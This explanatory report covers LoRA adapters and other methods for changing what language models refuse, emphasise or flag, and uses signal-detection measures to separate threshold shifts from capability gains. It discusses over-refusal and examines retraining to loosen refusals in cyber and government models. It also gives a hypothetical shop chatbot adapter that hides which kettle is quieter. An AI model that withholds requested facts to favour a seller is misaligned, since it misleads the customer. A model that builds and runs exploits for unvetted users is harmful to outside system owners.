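# Using Adapters to Change What Language Models Prioritise, Refuse or Flag Without Making Them More Capable

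## What is an adapter, and how does it change a language model?

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a finished language model to change its behaviour. The model's own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay frozen while the adapter trains. Some adapters teach a model a new task. Others mostly change how it uses abilities it already has, including how readily it refuses requests, what it emphasises and when it adds a warning. In this report, "behaviour shaping" means changes of this second kind, as distinct from changes in capability, which is what a model can do correctly when it is set to try.

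In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained adapters that gave three openly available models a range of personas. When asked "Where can I buy steroids?", Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, answered "I can't help with that." With an adapter for a caring persona switched on, it wrote "I'd like to gently suggest exploring healthier approaches". Both answers are refusals, but the second has a different tone and suggests an alternative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across academic subjects, the model scored 67.4% without the adapter and 65.3% with it, a gap well inside the margin of error. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, went from 74.1% to 74.4% with the same persona.

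Scores on other tests did change. The caring version of Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. An unchanged score on one test is therefore weak evidence that an adapter has not changed a model's capability.

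### Where an adapter sits in the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layer as an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block that transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

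Most of this computation is multiplying hidden states by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Training sets those numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token in a very large body of text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the largest models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training uses far less data, covers a narrower range of behaviour, and turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Developers usually add an adapter after both stages. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. The alternative, full fine-tuning, adjusts every weight.

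The word "adapter" covers a family of methods. *Adapters* (2023), a paper about a software library, applies it to any method that trains few weights and keeps them modular. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) describes bottleneck adapters, which are small extra layers inside each layer of the frozen model. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposes prefix tuning, which trains a short run of vectors placed before the text. The model attends to these vectors as if they were tokens.

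Both designs have drawbacks every time the model runs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found that bottleneck adapters slowed a mid-sized GPT-2 model by 20 to 30% when it processed one short text at a time, and they pointed out that a prefix takes up space the input could have used. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), avoids both problems and is now the most common kind of adapter.

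### The LoRA formula

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with a modified matrix W':

W' = W + (α/r)BA

The original matrix, W, stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The number r is the rank. Before BA is added, it is multiplied by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses. Dividing by r lets the developer change the rank without retuning everything else. Maiya and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an α of 128, so they multiplied BA by 2.

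B and A contain far fewer numbers than the matrix they modify. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each containing about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A for one of these matrices contain 65,536 numbers each, and their total of 131,072 is 0.8% of the full matrix. Lower ranks reduce this further. Thinking Machines calculated that a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trained numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

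Rank also limits what the adapter can do. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Multiplying a hidden state by A gives one number, which measures how far the hidden state points in A's direction. The adapter multiplies B by that number and adds the result to the matrix's output. It can therefore change the output only along B's direction, by an amount that depends on the input. A rank-16 adapter combines sixteen such pairs, so it can change the output in up to sixteen independent directions, while full fine-tuning of the same matrix can change it in up to 4,096.

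A LoRA adapter sometimes needs only one direction per matrix to change what a model refuses. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained such rank-1 adapters to make three reasoning models refuse harmful requests. The adapted models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the originals, with slight drops in some cases. However, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns less efficiently than full fine-tuning when the training set exceeds the adapter's capacity.

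### How developers train one

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. The developer collects requests and pairs each with the answer the model should give. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts A and B in small steps to raise the probability the model assigns to each successive token of the example answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their adapters this way, on harmful requests paired with refusals.

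Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used version that learns directly from these pairs, without a separate model to score answers. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the gap in the original model. To train their persona adapters, Maiya and colleagues had a different model, GLM 4.5 Air, write the preferred answers after prompting it with a description of the persona. The model being trained wrote the rejected answers without that description. They then trained the model to imitate 12,000 transcripts in which it described its own character or conversed with itself, and combined the adapters from the two rounds into one.

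The training method can determine whether an adapter works. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tried to make language models use fewer constructions like "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." An adapter trained on 570 preference pairs ranked those pairs well, but it increased the construction's frequency in new Italian text from 60.3 to 68.9 times per 10,000 words. Training an adapter to imitate 797 plainly worded answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The pilots were small and used different amounts of data, so they do not settle which method is better in general. However, they show that an adapter can learn to distinguish good answers from bad ones without making the model write good ones.

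LoRA also works with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and trains it towards the high-scoring ones. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

### Scaling, swapping and merging

Because BA is a separate term in a sum, whoever runs the model can multiply it by any number. Zero gives the original model, one applies the adapter at full strength, and values in between apply it at partial strength. Boggia tried five settings of the imitation-trained adapter and counted uses of the figure per 10,000 words.

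| Adapter strength | All texts | Promotional texts | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 61.4 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 55.9 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 4.7 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

The overall rate falls steadily, but in promotional writing a weak setting made the habit worse before a stronger one suppressed it. Each genre was tested with only two prompts, so the figures for each are rough. Still, anyone who relies on an intermediate setting has reason to test it on the kind of text they will use it for.

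Switching adapters is just as easy. Many developers run open models with Hugging Face's software, and its documentation, *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, lists commands that turn off all adapters, activate one of several, or replace one with another while the model stays loaded. A single server can hold one large model and give each customer a different adapter. Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes as adapters sharing one model, against 35 terabytes as full copies. Some adapters switch on partway through a conversation, which matters mainly for flagging.

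A developer can also merge the adapter by computing W' once and storing it in place of W. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original and has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, which hides the adapter from users. An unmerged adapter comes as a separate file, with a configuration file that names the model it belongs to. Merging leaves a single set of matrices, with nothing to mark which part of each number came from the adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide calls the result a "standalone model". Anyone who still has B and A can use them to undo the merge, and anyone with the original weights can compare the two versions. A person who downloads only the merged model depends on what its publisher says about it. Someone who uses a model through a website sees no files in either case.

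### How adapters differ from prompts and steering

A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of the conversation, such as an instruction to be brief or to avoid medical advice. It doesn't change the model's weights, takes very little effort to write, and can be reversed at once by anyone who can edit it. An operator can reword an instruction but cannot set its strength to, say, 40%.

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In a common form, the developer averages the hidden states for texts that show some trait and subtracts the average for texts that do not. The resulting vector v is multiplied by a strength s and added to the hidden state h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + sv. The effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

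Prompts have done surprisingly well in direct comparisons with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could work a given concept into the answers of two Gemma-2 models while keeping the answers fluent and relevant. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, ahead of most steering methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on models from the same family and also measured side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. No steering method had a stronger effect than its main prompting method without also doing more damage.

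Unlike those tests, the one by Maiya and colleagues included users who push back. They told their models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then checked whether the persona was still recognisable. Prompted models often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering preserved the persona better than prompting on two of the three models, and trained adapters preserved it best on average. This gives operators a reason to train an adapter when they want a behaviour to persist even if users try to talk the model out of it, although a prompt may be enough in a cooperative conversation.

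Adapters and steering work more similarly inside the model than their descriptions suggest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models and then replaced each adapter's output with its average over many inputs. This left one constant vector per matrix, the same for every request, which is very nearly steering. For traits such as answering in a set language, persona or format, the constant vectors alone kept 88% of the adapter's effect, while the adapter without them kept 33%. The constant vectors kept less, 74%, when the adapter had to supply an arbitrary rule such as a letter cipher. Much of a behavioural adapter's effect therefore comes from pushing every input in the same direction, which the adapter learns in training.

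### Prioritising, refusing and flagging

A model prioritises a consideration when it gives it more space, more weight or an earlier place in an answer than others. Suppose a buyer asks which of two used cars to choose. One version of a model opens with the price and mentions the crash-test results near the end, while another does the reverse. Both versions may contain the same information about the cars, but the buyer may choose differently depending on which one answers.

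Refusing means declining to do what a request asks, as Llama did with the steroids. A common failure is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

Flagging a case means attaching a warning, label or referral to it for someone else to act on. An assistant that sorts messages for a doctor's surgery might flag one that mentions chest pain so that a nurse reads it first. Greenewald and colleagues describe adapters that check an answer the original model has just given, for instance whether it is faithful to the source document or how certain the model is of it. A refusal involves only the model and the user, whereas a flag leaves the decision to a nurse, a moderator or another program, and its value depends on whether anyone acts on it.

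## Who uses adapters to change behaviour, and for what purposes?

Software companies, security teams, government agencies and individual writers use language models retrained to behave differently. Products whose makers confirm that they used an adapter are usually narrow tools, such as a checker that reports whether an answer meets a list of requirements. Makers of the best-known models retrained to refuse less describe their training much more vaguely.

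### Adapters in commercial software

In 2025 Apple opened the language model built into its phones and computers to outside developers. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists LoRA fine-tuning among the tools for developers. *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple's guide to the training toolkit, suggests an adapter when an app needs the model to follow a style, format or policy, to know a subject in depth, or to answer more consistently than prompting allows. Apple estimates that training an adapter takes 100 to 1,000 example answers for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Members of Apple's developer programme could train and test adapters themselves, but had to request Apple's permission before releasing an app that used one.

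Apple describes adapters as a way to teach the model "new skills", so it does not present them as changing behaviour alone. It tells developers to evaluate each adapter's quality and safety themselves.

Apple is now closing the scheme. Each adapter works only with the model version it was trained on, so a system update that replaces the model makes the adapter useless. In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum for a toolkit that would work with the next operating systems, and was told in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* instead describes profiles that let an app swap models, tools and instructions during a session. Apple still uses adapters in its own products, and lists specialised ones for photo-editing features that run on its image model.

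IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* presents three libraries of ready-made adapters for Granite 4.1, IBM's family of open models. One library helps systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, for example by rewriting a search query or adding citations. Another checks requirements and estimates certainty, and the third checks safety, factual accuracy and compliance with a policy. Developers can download whichever adapters they need.

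IBM reports that one of these adapters, the requirement checker, made a model better at judging whether an answer satisfies a set of constraints. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite model scored 51% on this task when prompted and 84% with the adapter, using IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. Both figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on answers that satisfy the constraints and answers that don't, so guessing would score 50%. The prompted model did barely better than that, and the adapter taught it, or at least enabled it, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

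People who use a product built this way may not know that it contains an adapter. IBM calls such functions "intrinsics", and *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025) notes that the definition does not require an adapter. A developer sends the function an answer to check and gets a verdict back in a fixed format. IBM could replace the adapter behind it with a prompt or another model, and the developer's code would stay the same.

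Developers can pay a company to train an adapter for them. In 2025 Greenewald and colleagues named OpenAI, Together AI and Predibase among the companies offering LoRA fine-tuning as a service.

### Writing in one person's style

Adapters are small enough for every user to have one. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes InMyStyle, which runs on the user's own computer and rewrites AI-edited text to bring it closer to that user's style. Three language models paraphrased 487 paragraphs from one researcher's scientific papers, and the adapter learned from most of the resulting pairs to turn a paraphrase back into the original.

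The rewritten text seemed less machine-made but hardly more like the researcher's. Five AI judges scored it 22% lower than the paraphrases for how AI-written it seemed. A classifier trained to recognise the researcher's paragraphs gave the rewrites an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the researcher's, where 0.5 favours neither answer. Models with half a billion to seven billion weights did about equally well. These results all come from one person's papers, so they may not hold for more distinctive writers.

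Style adapters can also seem to work better than they do. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) trained one adapter for each of 294 commenters on Korean Wikipedia, using up to eight comments per person. AI judges then compared the output of each person's own adapter with that of an adapter trained on somebody else. The judges preferred the person's own adapter 75.4% of the time when given comments from the training set as a reference, but 63.4% of the time when given comments the adapter had never seen. Chance would be 50%, so the adapters had picked up something of each person's style, but a developer who tests against the training texts will overestimate how much.

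### Models that refuse less for vetted users

Security professionals often need a model to do things that attackers also ask for. To confirm that a repair works, for instance, they may have to write code that exploits the original flaw. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the limits for people who prove their identity and line of work.

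OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with two requests. The first is for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions, but it writes the exploit for a verified defender. The second request is to run that exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 declines this even for the verified defender, while a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds the attack and runs it successfully on a test server.

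Verified defenders may be getting different answers from GPT-5.5 without any retraining. OpenAI attributes the change to fewer refusals by classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. However, its example of an ordinary refusal has two versions, one in which the system blocks the chat and one in which GPT-5.5 itself refuses. Relaxing a classifier would not obviously prevent the model's own refusal. OpenAI may also be telling the model that the user is a verified defender, but it does not say.

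GPT-5.5-Cyber did have extra training. OpenAI wrote that the model is "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and that it was not intended to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a developer describing a change in behaviour without a gain in capability. However, OpenAI described only its intent and gave no test scores to support the claim.

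The other models in the series do not fit that description. OpenAI introduced the first in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and the two most recent in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* and *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) covered an update in between.

| Model (2026) | Change in behaviour | Change in capability, according to OpenAI |
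|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Refuses less legitimate security work | New abilities, including analysis of compiled programs without their source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Refuses less | No significant increase intended |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June update | More permissive | More capable |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Refuses fewer of certain high-risk tasks | Better at some specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws |
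| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Stays within the scope that researchers set | Better at finding and fixing flaws |

In these descriptions, OpenAI mentions training and fine-tuning but not adapters. An adapter would be a plausible choice, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-1 LoRAs to change what models refuse, but OpenAI doesn't confirm here that it used one.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, from eSecurity Planet, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal testing, far more than the general model it is based on. This doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is more skilled, because a model that refuses less will complete more requests even if its skills are the same.

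OpenAI restricts who can use the permissive models. It combines GPT-5.6-Cyber with identity checks, monitoring and extra account controls. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. When OpenAI released the April model, it warned that customers whose data it does not keep might face limits, because it can see less of what they do.

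Anthropic has made a similar offer to the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions of its model Claude that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic also claims that these models are more capable, with a better understanding of intelligence documents and greater proficiency in languages important to national security. It published no scores with the announcement and did not say how it trained the models.

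In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776 for anyone to download. It is a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. The company called its method post-training and published a complete set of weights. Merging an adapter into a model also produces a complete set of weights, so the release does not show whether Perplexity used an adapter.

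### Why operators choose an adapter

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is usually to write a prompt, and Apple tells developers to try that before they train anything. But the model has to process the prompt with every request. If getting the right format takes a page of instructions and examples, each answer arrives a little later, and some may still be wrong. An adapter trained on the same examples can work with a very short prompt.

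A runtime policy, such as OpenAI's classifiers, is easier to vary between customers because the operator can relax it for one account only, without changing the model. But a filter only controls what gets through. It cannot make the model warmer or more concise, or make it answer a question it refuses.

Full fine-tuning can change more than an adapter, but it leaves the operator with another complete model to store and run. Apple's adapters take up about 160 megabytes each. Its smaller on-device model has about three billion weights, so a separate copy for each app would take up about 750 megabytes, even at two bits per weight. For ten apps, the copies would take up 7.5 gigabytes and the adapters 1.6. The saving is much greater for large models, as Hu and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.

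Ordinary LoRA slows a system down when it switches between adapters in the middle of a conversation. A model saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new word. A LoRA adapter changes the weights that produced those results, so the model must reprocess the whole conversation. Activated LoRA avoids this by applying the adapter only from the point where the system calls it. Greenewald and colleagues found that a checker built this way could run up to 35 times as fast as one using ordinary LoRA, depending on the model and the length of the text. The speedup on a whole task was smaller, because the original model still had to write the answer that the checker examined. Activated adapters also sometimes needed a higher rank to perform well.

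Keeping adapters separate also makes a system easier to maintain. If a company trains one adapter to do five jobs, adding a sixth means training it again, which may break something that worked before. If each job has its own adapter, a team can replace its own without changing the others. The company can also switch off an unmerged adapter that causes problems.

The main disadvantage, as Apple's developers found, is that an adapter is tied to the exact weights it was trained on, whereas a prompt written for one model will often work on its successor after some testing. Someone has to keep the training data, retrain the adapter for each new model and test it again. This may be one reason adapters are most attractive for small models. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that large models may have less need for fine-tuning, and IBM's example of a three-billion-weight model that could barely do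 better than guessing when prompted fits that view.

### When is a change in behaviour legitimate?

These cases suggest that an operator should make this kind of change only if it has the authority to do so, the change is in users' interest, and users can find out about it.

The authority to change a model's behaviour often comes from its licence. DeepSeek released R1 on terms that allowed others to modify it, so Perplexity did not need to ask permission. When the developer keeps control of the model, the customer has to negotiate, and the two may disagree. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes such a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had offered the government a model with fewer refusals, but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use and labelled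 the company a security risk, which a federal judge called retaliation.

A change can serve the user and still harm someone else. A style adapter carries little of this risk, because the person who supplies the texts also uses the result. But if OpenAI gives a model that writes exploits to the wrong person, the victim will be the owner of another computer system, who never consented. The identity checks and monitoring exist mostly to protect such outsiders, so the test has to consider their interests as well as the user's.

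Most users need to know what has changed in a model more than how it was changed. A security team has to know that GPT-5.5-Cyber will attack a live system when asked. If the model uses an adapter, the adapter's rank makes no difference to the team, although it could matter to a researcher or a regulator. What the law requires operators to disclose is a separate question.

A chatbot tuned to favour a shop's own products is harder to judge. Suppose a kitchen shop trains an adapter that makes the chatbot on its website more likely to recommend the shop's own brand of kettle. The shop has the authority to decide what its chatbot promotes, just as it decides what goes in the window, and it can disclose this in a notice above the chat. But the customer is asking for advice, and the shop earns more from some answers than from others, so the advice may not serve the customer's interest.

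The harm depends largely on what the customer asks. If the question is "Which kettles do you sell?", listing the shop's own brand first does little harm. But if the customer says that noise matters most and asks which of two kettles is quieter, a chatbot that praises the design of the shop's kettle and omits that the other one is quieter leaves the customer without the information they asked for. A notice saying that the shop promotes its own products doesn't fix this, because the customer still can't tell that the adapter changed this particular answer.

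It seems reasonable to let the shop influence the order and emphasis among products that suit the customer about equally well, provided it says so. It should not change or leave out the answer to a direct question about price, safety or performance. One could object that everyone expects a shop to push its own goods and makes allowances for it. That is fair when the chatbot carries the shop's name and sounds like a salesperson, but less convincing when the shop presents it as an impartial adviser, which gives customers a reason to be less wary.

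Using a system prompt to make the chatbot recommend the shop's own brand would be no fairer than using the adapter, but it would be easier to check because an inspector could read the instruction. An adapter file contains only numbers, so the inspector would have to ask the chatbot the same questions with the adapter on and off, and compare the kettles it recommends.

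## How can a change in behaviour be told apart from a change in capability?

Asking a model the same questions with its adapter on and off shows whether its answers have changed, but not why. Suppose the model refuses more harmful requests with the adapter on. It may have become better at recognising harm, which would be a gain in capability, or it may refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which is used to study judgements made from uncertain evidence, can separate these explanations.

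### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

The calculation uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, so F measures over-refusal. If the model fulfils every request it does not refuse, its harmful compliance rate is 1 − H. For a model that flags cases, H is the share of cases needing a flag that it flags, and F is the share of other cases that it flags.

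The theory treats the model as if it scored every request for how harmful it looks and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. In the simplest version, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for a curve's spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from H and F:

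d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is about 1 and z(15.9%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. A c of 0 means that it fails to refuse harmful requests at the same rate as it refuses harmless ones. A positive c means that it tends not to refuse, and a negative c means that it refuses readily.

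If the threshold moves while the bell curves stay fixed, H and F rise or fall together. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a model with better discriminability has a curve that bows further towards the corner where H is 100% and F is zero. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the bell curves are equally wide, a d' of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, and a d' of 3 to about 0.98.

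### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses 84.1% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones. The z values of these rates are 1 and −1, so d' is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. With an adapter, the model refuses 69.1% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones. The z values are now 0.5 and −1.5, so d' is still 2, but c has risen to 0.5. The model has become less likely to refuse, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

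The table compares this adapter with one that improves discriminability. It assumes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and a model that fulfils every request it does not refuse.

| | Original model | Adapter that moves the threshold | Adapter that improves discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Harmless requests refused (F) | 15.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
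| d' | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, out of 50 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 950 | 151 | 64 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 92.1% | 93.3% |

Moving the threshold raises accuracy by eight points because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 19 to one. The model with this adapter is almost as accurate as the model with the adapter that improves discriminability, but it fulfils about five times as many harmful requests. A model that refused nothing would be more accurate than either, at 95%. If half the requests were harmful, moving the threshold would lower accuracy from 84.1% to 81.2%.

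Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of request equal weight, so it doesn't depend on the mix of requests in the test, but it still doesn't show the model's threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

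The same problem affects IBM's result for its requirement checker. The prompted model may have scored near chance because it could not tell good answers from bad ones. However, a model that could tell them apart but gave nearly every answer the same verdict would score just as low. Only the two separate rates could show which was the case.

### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Ten open models responded to the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under each prompt.

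The choice of prompt family affected the criterion (c) much more than discriminability (d'). Its partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was .286 for c and .080 for d'. The average c was 0.30 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models differed in this direction. At a d' of 2.4, which is close to the average, a model with a c of 0.30 refuses 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model with a c of 0.55 refuses 74% and 4%. More specific instructions also made the models more likely to refuse, without reliably changing d'. Discriminability depended mostly on the model.

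Some of the measurements were rough. Three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the effect on the criterion was still larger, at .215 against .060. Another language model sorted the answers into types, and a human rater agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105. The calculation also counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when the request was harmful.

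More importantly, this experiment tested prompts, not adapters. It shows that a few sentences of instruction can move the threshold. An adapter changes the calculations the model performs on a request, so it could improve or damage discriminability in ways a prompt would not.

### What adapters change

Dong and colleagues trained adapters, but they studied when a model is ready to act rather than when it refuses. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so knowing what a humidifier does is not enough to answer. A fixed rule scores each question by how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. The researchers plotted how often a model answered yes against this score. The steepness of the curve measures discriminability. The score at which the curve crosses 50%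 measures the criterion, and a positive value means the model is too reluctant to act.

To move the criterion on its own, researchers first found a steering vector that made a model say yes more often. They then trained a rank-16 LoRA to make the unsteered model answer as the steered one did, without using the correct answers in training. In a separate experiment, they trained a LoRA of the same design on the correct answers.

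| Model | Steepness: original | Steepness: copying steered answers | Steepness: correct answers | Criterion: original | Criterion: copying steered answers | Criterion: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

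Copying the steered answers moved the criterion towards acting on all four models, although the change on Gemma fell just short of statistical significance. The curves' steepness did not change significantly on any model. Accuracy rose by one to five points, as expected for models that started out too reluctant to act. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same size moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and made every curve steeper, while training on shuffled answers lowered accuracy.

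Two adapters with the same rank, attached to the same parts of the same model, can therefore have quite different effects. Here the training data determined whether the adapter changed only the threshold or also changed discriminability (d'). The gain in discriminability did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks, where adapters trained on correct answers had mixed effects on d' and did no better than those trained on shuffled answers.

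The change in criterion carried over more widely, appearing on six other benchmarks in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. It raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but mostly lowered it where a model had been too ready to act, in one case by almost ten points.

These adapters partly learned to prefer the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked, for instance, whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the change reversed too. But the criterion also moved on two benchmarks where "yes" was not a possible answer, and it moved further there than after training that simply favoured "yes". When testing an adapter that answers "Should this case be flagged?", it is worth asking the opposite question too.

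A model's d' can rise without the model acquiring new information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained LoRAs on a seven-billion-weight model, OLMo 2, using about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. On unseen news texts, d' reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training on random labels. Yet Laubrock could already read authorship from the original model's hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. The adapter made the model's answers depend on information that had not previously affected them. This is an example of elicitation, bringing out a capability the model already had but did not show.

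### When the measures mislead

Even a setting that seems to affect only the threshold may do more. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) predicted that temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, would move only the threshold. Three models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Cacioli used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

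The criterion moved as predicted, but AUC also rose, by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy on one set of questions even fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher temperature had changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made the wrong answers easier to pick out.

An adapter changes a model's answers as well as its confidence in them, so a higher AUC based on that confidence is weak evidence of greater capability. A refusal test avoids part of this problem because the requests are labelled harmful or harmless before the model sees them.

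Cacioli also tried a cautious system prompt and found that it lowered discriminability but barely moved the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the opposite for refusals, so their result may not hold for other tasks.

The formulas for d' and c can mislead because they assume that both bell curves have the same width. Suppose the scores of harmful requests are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of harmless ones. At one threshold, a model refuses 74.8% of harmful and 15.9% of harmless requests, which gives a d' of 1.67. If the threshold rises by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, the model refuses 50% of harmful and 2.3% of harmless requests, and d' rises to 2, so discriminability appears to have improved although only the threshold has moved.

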